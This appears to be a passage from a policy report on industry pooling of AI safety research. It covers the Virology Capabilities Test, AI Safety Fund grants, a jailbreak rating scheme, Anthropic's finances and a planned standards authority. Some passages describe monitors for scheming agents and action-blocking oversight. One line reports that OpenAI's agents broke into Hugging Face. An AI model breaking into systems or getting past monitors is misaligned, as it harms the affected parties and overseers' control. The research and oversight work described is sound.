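The best-known work the fund has supported is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 322 questions that measures how well an AI model can solve practical virology lab problems. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, developed the test with the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC. The researchers finished it in early 2025.

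AI companies needed such a test because existing ones mostly measured textbook knowledge. A model can correctly answer many questions about viruses without being able to explain why a researcher's experiment failed. Such practical advice is useful for developing vaccines, but it could also help someone trying to make a biological weapon.

Virologists with doctorates wrote the questions and checked each other's work. Each question describes a laboratory situation, often with a photograph or microscope image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, the writers looked for knowledge that a competent laboratory worker needs but cannot easily find through a web search. SecureBio explains in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that the writers concentrated on methods that could also be misused, but left out general molecular biology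 and openly hazardous material.

The researchers also gave the test to virologists, who answered questions in their own specialties and could use the internet. The virologists scored 22.1 per cent on average, while OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8 per cent. Compared with each expert on the questions that expert had answered, o3 outscored 94 per cent of them, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*. All but one of the leading models did better than the average expert. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6 per cent, TIME reported.

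The experts could know their field well and still score low, because the test gives credit only when a person or model selects every correct answer. If a virologist judges each of five statements correctly 75 per cent of the time, the chance of judging all five correctly is 0.75⁵, or about 24 per cent. The comparison between models and experts is still fair, because both face the same rule.

| Who took the test | When | Score |
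|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialties | Early 2025 | 22.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Early 2025 | 37.6% |
| o3 | Early 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, before release | Mid-2026 | About 54% |

GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. The score for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Small differences in the table may reflect how each tester ran the model, but models have clearly improved steadily. They are still far from a perfect score, so the test can still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that VCT was the only one of the three most common tests of biological risk that models had not largely mastered.

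### Who has used the virology test

VCT has become close to a standard test among AI developers. According to TakeOverBench, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 describes it as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* uses VCT to show that Claude went from below expert level to well above it within a year. OpenAI has let SecureBio run the test on models before their release. The SecureBio dashboard reports scores for models from nine companies, all tested with the same settings.

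Two companies that are not on the Forum's list of members, xAI and Reflection, have also benefited. The researchers recommended that AI companies remove the most dangerous virology skills from public systems and give them only to researchers at institutions with suitable safety rules. xAI added safeguards as a result of the paper, according to the Center for AI Safety. Reflection, which released its first open-weight model in 2026, used the text-only part of the test, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

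Competitors can also use the test, and this kind of spillover usually discourages firms from paying for research. Here it does the members little harm, because the test does not give competitors a better product to sell. Members may even benefit if using the test makes a competitor's model less likely to cause an accident that brings new rules for everyone. Sharing the test also avoids duplicate work, since each company would otherwise have to recruit its own virologists to write questions.

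A high score does not necessarily mean real danger, however, because a person who gets good advice may still fail in the laboratory. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, acknowledge that it is still unclear how scores on such tests translate into real-world risk.

To help answer this question, the Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit concerned with pandemics, funded a study in which novices attempt a laboratory procedure. One group can use a leading AI model and the other only the internet. According to the Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, independent biosafety and national security experts will review the results before deciding on their release.

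*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial that fits this description, in which AI help made no significant difference to whether 153 novices completed a core set of tasks. The models that novices used in 2025 already outscored most virologists on VCT, so the result is a good reason not to treat a VCT score as a measure of what an amateur can do. It is weaker evidence about trained biologists or the stronger models of late 2026.

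### Mostly tests, some safeguards, little basic research

Another first-round grant paid Nemesys Insights to write roughly 1,000 prompts that test whether a model will help with bacterial weapons. When the Forum published its annual report, it was still withholding the prompts and the related papers while reviewers considered whether releasing them would be dangerous. This secrecy is easy to defend, but it prevents outsiders from judging the quality of the work.

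The second-round grants can be sorted by their titles. Some could fit more than one row, but moving them would not change the overall pattern much.

| Kind of work | Second-round recipients and subjects |
|---|---|
| Evaluation tools and studies (7) | SecureBio: harmful tasks by AI agents. FutureHouse: AI-designed experiments. Faculty AI: automated tests for biosecurity risks. FAR.AI: the gap between models' safeguards and their attackers. Morgan State University: cybersecurity work with and without AI. Nemesys Insights: a benchmark and a study of human users. University of Illinois: cyber risks from agents that operate computers. |
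| Applied safeguards (3) | Apollo Research: monitors for scheming agents. California Institute of Technology: detection of biological threats that mimic known proteins. Institute for Decentralized AI: oversight of networks of agents. |
| Closest to basic research (1) | University of Toronto: how sanctions regulate groups of AI agents. |

SecureBio has produced its clearest results so far in its work on agents, which are AI systems that use other software to carry out tasks in many steps. One of SecureBio's tests, ABC-Bench, includes writing code for a laboratory robot. Another, ABLE, has nine tasks that follow a process for designing proteins. SecureBio presented several of these projects at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

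Mueller and Donoughe report that agents could use protein-design tools well but did not apply their knowledge consistently over many steps. GPT-5.5 did better than the median expert on ABC-Bench. On ABLE it refused so many of the tasks that SecureBio could conclude little about its ability. SecureBio names the Forum as a funder of its research on agents. But the conference took place at about the same time as the second-round announcement, so other money must have paid for at least some of the early work.

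Apollo Research's project is an example of an applied safeguard. "Scheming" means that an AI agent secretly pursues aims its users did not give it. A black-box monitor tries to catch this from the agent's visible behaviour alone, so researchers outside the AI companies can work on one without access to the model's internal workings. Without that access, the approach is less suitable for finding out why models scheme.

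The University of Toronto's project is the closest to research done without a product in mind. It examines how AI agents in a group punish one another for breaking rules, a behavior social scientists have long studied in people. But it could also lead to ways of controlling groups of agents, so it is basic research only in a loose sense.

The grants therefore favour measurement over understanding. The fund's donors intended this, since one of its stated aims was to enable independent, standardized testing. It also follows from the size of the grants, because the average of $470,000 can pay a small team to build a test but cannot support a research group for a decade. Mueller and Donoughe write that a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, allowed SecureBio to plan further ahead.

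### Sharing warnings and rating jailbreaks

Much of the Forum's work doesn't involve grants. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in AI models, such as ways to get past their safeguards; threats from people who try to steal or manipulate models; and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes the agreement as the first of its kind.

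Such an agreement requires less of competitors than joint research does. SEMATECH's members were reluctant to discuss the manufacturing processes they competed on, but an AI company loses little by warning a competitor about an attacker. The agreement covers only member firms so far, although the Forum's mandate also includes sharing information with governments, universities and civil society.

The Forum also publishes guidance, and by the end of July 2026 its *Publications* page listed 18 short issue briefs and 5 longer technical reports. The technical reports mostly explain how to carry out a frontier AI framework, a company's plan for dealing with severe risks as its models become more capable. They cover how to test for dangerous capabilities, when to apply stronger safeguards and how to use outside assessors. A 2025 brief proposes three levels of disclosure for biological tests, from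 results companies should publish to results they should keep private.

In November 2026 the Forum released a scheme for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. Jailbreaks are repeatable ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the scheme to the system that security specialists use to score software flaws. As with software flaws, two companies without a shared scale may rate the same jailbreak differently, and staff may work on a harmless one before a dangerous one.

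The scheme combines four scores for a jailbreak: how much capability it gives an attacker, how wide a range of tasks it enables, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that anyone can use but that reveals only public information would matter less than one that gives a skilled attacker a new ability.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* calls this version of the framework preliminary and invites comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings and whether those ratings match real differences in risk. Until it has done so, the framework is a sensible but unproven proposal. Executives from every member except Meta gave statements supporting it.

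### A standards body with a small grant fund

Of the four kinds of pool, the Forum is mainly the kind that agrees on standards and practices. It also makes grants through the AI Safety Fund, but only temporarily unless the fund gets more money. It does not run a shared laboratory or, as EPRI does, hire contractors to carry out a research programme for its members.

The strongest defence of the Forum is that its founders never meant it to be a laboratory. Its three official tasks are to identify good practices, advance the science and help organizations share information. It can identify good practices and help share information cheaply, because the members' own specialists supply most of the knowledge. The Forum's $3 million of revenue doesn't include their time, so it understates what the companies contribute. A single company also cannot create a common scale for jailbreaks or an agreement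 to exchange warnings, however much it spends on research.

VCT supports this defence, because a grant programme whose first round cost $4 million helped produce a test that all the leading American companies know and several use. A larger budget would not necessarily have bought something more useful.

Critics can reply that the Forum made advancing the science one of its own tasks, and that 23 grants in about three years contribute little to it. The members also have a great deal of control. They appoint the whole board, pay all the fees and, since 2025, have overseen the organization that runs the fund. None of the directors represents the public, a regulator or the philanthropists who helped pay for the grants.

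In an essay mentioned in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Stephen Casper and Laura Hiscott argue that corporate capture of AI research recalls the tobacco industry and hinders sensible policy. That comparison does not fit the AI Safety Fund's best-known result, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), well. Cigarette companies paid for research that distracted from their products' dangers, whereas VCT drew attention to a danger in the donors' own products, and its creators called for restrictions on them.

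In 2026 SecureBio also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from Forum member OpenAI, refused only 66 per cent of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused more than 90 per cent. But SecureBio did this testing for OpenAI, not under a Forum grant. Because it licenses its tests to several AI companies, part of its income comes from the firms it assesses.

This evidence is limited because Meridian was still running the fund when it supported VCT. The Forum has not yet had to decide what to do with an embarrassing result from a grant that it, rather than Meridian, had awarded. The choice of subjects is also a concern, as it was with the tobacco council. Most of the grants deal with misuse by outsiders or the behaviour of AI agents, and none of their titles suggests a study of how the companies make decisions about safety.

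Some of the members seem to want a separate organization for stricter standards. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a report in The Information that the three companies hope to launch this authority by early 2027, modeled on the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, certify outside auditors and require companies to report incidents. It would have no government oversight, and its enforcement powers are still unclear. If it goes ahead, it could take over some of the Forum's work on standards, but the reported plan includes no funding for research.

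## Could a pool replace the AI companies' own safety research?

The question is based on the assumption that competition will reduce AI companies' profits and that the companies will then cut their safety research. By late 2026 there was some evidence of pressure on prices but almost no evidence of cuts to safety research.

### Are margins falling?

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which filed to sell shares in October 2026. Its revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter, 47 per cent more than in the second, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

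Price competition did not cause most of that change. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead. It also recorded $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

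Anthropic's adjusted margin, which leaves out those charges and share-based pay, fell from 19 to 15 per cent. But *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the adjusted margin for the first half at only 10 per cent, which implies a loss in the first quarter. One weaker quarter after a sharp improvement is not enough to establish a trend.

Price cuts had some effect on the margin. Anthropic reported that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. If customers had used its models just as much at the old prices, the adjusted margin would have been about 18 per cent instead of 15. The true effect was probably smaller, because lower prices encourage customers to use the models more.

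Rival models do not seem to be interchangeable yet. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links slower growth partly to a period when Anthropic's models had lost ground to OpenAI's. In a commodity market, such differences in quality would hardly matter. The episode also suggests that customers can switch quickly to a competitor, so a company's margin depends on staying ahead.

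Anthropic also has to stay ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a company's lead over them shrank from twelve months to three, each new model would have a quarter as long to earn back its cost, even if its margin looked healthy at first. Anthropic's accounts cannot show how long its lead will last. They also cover only one company, and Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta earn most of their money from other businesses.

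### Have the companies cut safety research?

In one week of July 2026, Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its research computing power for safety, according to company figures cited in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Safety accounted for about 12 per cent of the computing power used for research done by AI.

Anthropic calls these estimates conservative. They leave out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the computing power for filters that block dangerous requests. Safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, so its share of staff time may be larger than its share of computing power. But the estimates cover only one week, so they cannot show whether safety research is growing or shrinking.

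In September 2026, two researchers who had worked at Anthropic and Google DeepMind warned publicly that AI could kill people on a vast scale, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Their concern is serious, but it is not evidence that falling margins had reduced safety budgets.

There are still reasons to expect research cuts if profits fall. Electric utilities cut research before they had lost any customers. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing. Tully reports that 70 per cent of an earlier $630 billion total could not be cancelled. If revenue fell short, Anthropic would still have to pay those bills, and research salaries would be easier to cut.

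However, the same contracts could make some safety research cheaper. If customers used less computing power than expected, safety researchers could use the spare capacity, which the company would already have paid for. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so a few bad quarters would not force it to close a research team.

Anthropic's legal structure gives its safety research some further protection. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The founders will also hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, so outside investors could not easily order cuts. But neither arrangement sets a minimum budget for safety research, and the founders could decide on cuts themselves.

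### How large is the gap?

Anthropic's spending on computing gives a rough idea of how much a pool would have to replace. According to Sacra, an investor research site, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times what it spent on computing and infrastructure, which puts that spending at about $9.9 billion. Most of it may have gone to serving customers, but even if only a tenth went to research, and 6 per cent of that tenth to safety, Anthropic spent about $59 million on computing for safety research that quarter.

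That is almost 20 times the Frontier Model Forum's annual revenue of $3 million, before counting any salaries. The tenth is only an illustrative assumption. If half of Anthropic's computing bill went to research, the safety share would be nearly $300 million a quarter.

A more exact comparison would need an agreed definition of safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026) discuss this problem in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, a proposal for limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. They worry that companies would relabel work to avoid the limit, and they would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI.

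A pool that required members to maintain their own safety research would face the same problem. For example, a company could train its agents to follow instructions more reliably and count the whole project as safety research, even though the work would also improve the product. Computing power is at least easier to check than most other spending. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An auditor could see whether the share used for safety had fallen, provided the definition of safety research stayed the same.

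### What SEMATECH's dues would raise

SEMATECH's members paid annual dues of 1 per cent of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Sacra reports that Anthropic's larger customers brought in $26.1 billion over the year to September 2026, or 74 per cent of its revenue. Total revenue was therefore about $35.3 billion, and dues at SEMATECH's rate, without the cap, would be about $353 million.

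The other members' dues are harder to calculate because Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta sell AI as part of search, advertising, office software and cloud computing. Members would first have to agree on what counts as an AI sale. But SEMATECH's limits on dues make it possible to estimate a range without knowing each company's AI sales. Any company with AI sales above $1.5 billion would pay the maximum.

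| Rule for dues | Anthropic pays each year | All six members pay each year |
|---|---|---|
| The Forum's probable current fee | $0.5 million | $3 million |
| 1% of AI sales, with SEMATECH's limits | $15 million | $20–90 million |
| 1% of AI sales, without a maximum | $353 million | At least $358 million |

The lower figures assume that the other five members would pay only the $1 million minimum. The true totals would be much higher, since OpenAI alone has sales far above $1.5 billion. SEMATECH's maximum payment would be roughly $40 million in today's dollars, and six companies paying that much would raise about $240 million.

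The Forum could therefore collect many times its present income without straining its members. A payment of $15 million would be about 0.04 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue. An annual budget of $90 million could pay for about 190 grants a year at the AI Safety Fund's recent average of $470,000 per grant, compared with the 23 grants the fund has made since it began.

Uncapped dues would take a much larger share of profit if margins fell. Dues of 1 per cent of sales take about a fifteenth of profit at an adjusted margin of 15 per cent, a fifth at 5 per cent and half at 2 per cent. Members would therefore have the strongest reason to leave just when the pool was supposed to replace their own research. If they paid the dues out of their existing safety budgets, as SEMATECH's members may have done with their research budgets, total safety research would rise by less than the pool's income.

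### What outsiders can do with a grant

More money would help only with work that people outside the companies can do. The table compares four kinds of safety research.

| Work | Access needed | Computing power needed | Could a grant alone pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of released models | The public version, sometimes with safeguards switched off | Usually little, but more for long tests of agents | Mostly |
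| Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings | The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves | Enough to run the model many times and analyse the results | For open-weight models |
| New training methods | Weights, training data and the software used for training | Little for small models, a great deal for the largest | For early experiments |
| Tests of unreleased models | The company's permission, and often internal documents and staff | Varies from a few questions to thousands of long tasks | No |

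Evaluations of released models are the easiest part of safety research to move outside the AI companies. Once experts have written a test such as the Virology Capabilities Test, anyone with access to a model can run it cheaply, so a pool could take over much of this work.

Interpretability research requires access to a model's internals. An outside researcher can look for signs of deception in an open-weight model by recording its internal activity while it answers questions. The method may not work the same way on a company's larger model, whose weights the company guards because a thief could use them to copy the product. A grant can pay for the experiment on the open-weight model, but the company has to run or permit the one on its own model.

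A pool would face a similar problem with training methods. A university team might find a way to make a small model admit its mistakes more often. But only the company that trains a leading model can test the method on it, because the test requires including the method in the model's training, checking that it doesn't damage other abilities, and repeating the process if it does. Without in-house researchers, the company would lack the expertise, or "absorptive capacity", to apply the pool's results.

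Some safety work also depends on continuous access to a company's systems. Anthropic has software that checks what its AI agents are about to do and can stop them. In August 2026 it covered more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in every 47,000. Each week, a second system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 conversations for further checks, and people examine the 50 or so most urgent. Outsiders could help design such monitors but could not run them without continuous access.

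### Access to unreleased models

Tests of unreleased models matter most for preventing accidents, and money alone cannot buy the access they need. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

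METR went further when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that it could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on the removed material.

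That right is valuable because it lets readers know what they cannot check. It still gives them less than the Six Cities reanalysis, which the Health Effects Institute published in detail. But METR's work shows that outsiders can study a company's most sensitive research if the company gives them access.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to place evaluators from several organizations inside its offices, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents. If other companies did the same, a pool could pay for the evaluators. But the evaluators would need someone inside each company to answer their questions, so they would add to in-house safety work more than they would replace it.

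### When safety research helps a competitor

Tests for dangerous abilities, warnings about attackers and general methods for detecting deception are well suited to a pool, because competitors can use them too and the company that produces them loses little commercial advantage as a result.

Other safety research gives the company that does it an advantage. Customers will pay for an agent that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files, so a company has reason to develop better training methods and keep them secret. It would probably continue much of this work even if margins fell. A pool is less necessary for this kind of research, and members would be less willing to share their results.

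Research on dangerous internal uses of AI is the hardest kind for a pool to replace. METR's evidence about how fast Anthropic's research was moving would have helped the public judge the risk, but it might also have shown competitors how to speed up their own work, which gives a company a commercial reason to withhold the details. An AI pool would probably avoid such subjects, as SEMATECH came to avoid its members' manufacturing processes.

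### Philanthropy and the value of AI shares

Philanthropists already pay for more outside safety research than the Forum does. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the non-profit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That grant is three times the size of the AI Safety Fund.

Redwood has also shown how outside funding can be combined with inside access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and software, OpenAI brought in Redwood and another organization to investigate. Because a foundation already supported Redwood, OpenAI did not have to build an outside team from nothing, but Redwood's access still depended on OpenAI's choice to grant it.

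Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. His projection covers all causes and doesn't guarantee any money for AI safety. It also depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public.

Anthropic has also committed a 5 per cent stake to a public benefit fund, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). Tully reports that investors expected a valuation of $1.8–2.0 trillion, which would make the stake worth $90–100 billion. But it is unclear how much of this money, if any, will go to safety research, because Anthropic has named the labour market as one possible focus.

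Philanthropy would be a better substitute for in-house research if its money didn't depend on the AI industry. Suppose a donor holds $1 billion in AI shares and gives away 5 per cent of their value each year, or $50 million. If a price war cuts the value of the shares by 60 per cent, the annual grants fall to $20 million, at about the same time as the companies' own budgets shrink.

A foundation can reduce this risk by selling its shares early or making multi-year grants. Donors whose money comes from elsewhere are also less exposed. But funders who still hold most of their wealth in AI companies would offer little protection against a fall in AI profits. They may also find it awkward to pay for research that lowers the value of their shares, though Redwood's investigation of OpenAI suggests that they do not avoid critical work altogether.

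### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, took a different approach in July 2025, when it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Contributors include government agencies, charities, and companies such as Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI later added about $7.5 million, which helped bring the total to more than £27 million.

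The project gives researchers between £50,000 and £1 million, and some also receive computing time. A university team may have the right people for experiments on training methods and interpretability but not the chips, so the project suits this work better than a fund that gives only cash. Its subject is also closer to basic research than that of most AI Safety Fund grants.

A public institute also gives the companies less control over which research is done. In this respect the project is more like the Health Effects Institute than the Forum. But the British institute has no power to regulate AI companies, so it is a weaker counterweight than the US Environmental Protection Agency.

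The project's total funding of more than £27 million is still small compared with what one large company spends on safety research, and its grants do not oblige any company to open an unreleased model to the recipient. The project could not take over the daily work of a company's safety team, but it could keep some long-term research going through a downturn, particularly if the government maintained its share when companies withdrew.

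### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. It grew out of a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, for an American organization that would test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with the other two companies.

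The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. A draft White House order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new rules, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The White House then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

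The authority would set standards for testing, incident reports and auditors, and spell out how companies should carry out their existing safety promises. In late September its planners were still discussing candidates for senior posts, including former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, but had not approached all of them.

The planners had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself. The US Commerce Department already has a centre that tests AI models, but some of those involved thought it had too few resources. Hassabis wanted most of the money to come from industry, because large-scale testing needs skilled staff and a lot of computing power. If the authority did its own testing, it could become a much larger pool than the Forum.

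Critics doubt that the companies should write their own rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Others worry that the standards will keep out smaller developers, especially those that release open-weight models. According to Stan, Bill Gates has argued that self-regulation is not enough. One person who had worked with the Forum thought companies and policymakers sometimes create new organizations mainly to answer public concern.

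Defenders can point out that the alternative in 2026 was no common standard at all, rather than a strong federal regulator. Shared rules can also protect safety work from price competition. If only one company spends $50 million on testing a model, a competitor that skips the tests can charge less. Requiring both to run the tests removes that advantage. Mowshowitz takes a similar view of Anthropic's filing, which he reads to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but wants any wider slowdown in AI development to apply to the whole industry.

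This protection works only if the rules cover everyone who competes on price. The planners expected to leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first round of assessments, but could add these developers if their models became capable enough. The authority is modelled on the American body for brokerage firms, which has less of this weakness. The law requires most firms that sell investments to the public to join that body, and a federal agency oversees it.

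Setting standards also differs from paying for research, because a standard can require every company to use an existing test but cannot produce a new one. If the authority required companies to show that a new model was not hiding its true aims, and no reliable method existed, they would either fail the requirement or meet it with a weak test that gave false comfort. Someone would first have to pay for research into a reliable method, probably for several years and without knowing whether it would succeed.

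Standards could still increase the demand for such research. Once every company has to pass a test, they all have a financial reason to jointly fund a cheaper or more accurate version. But this demand would favour methods that help companies meet the next requirement over open-ended research on why models deceive people, which may not lead to a usable test.
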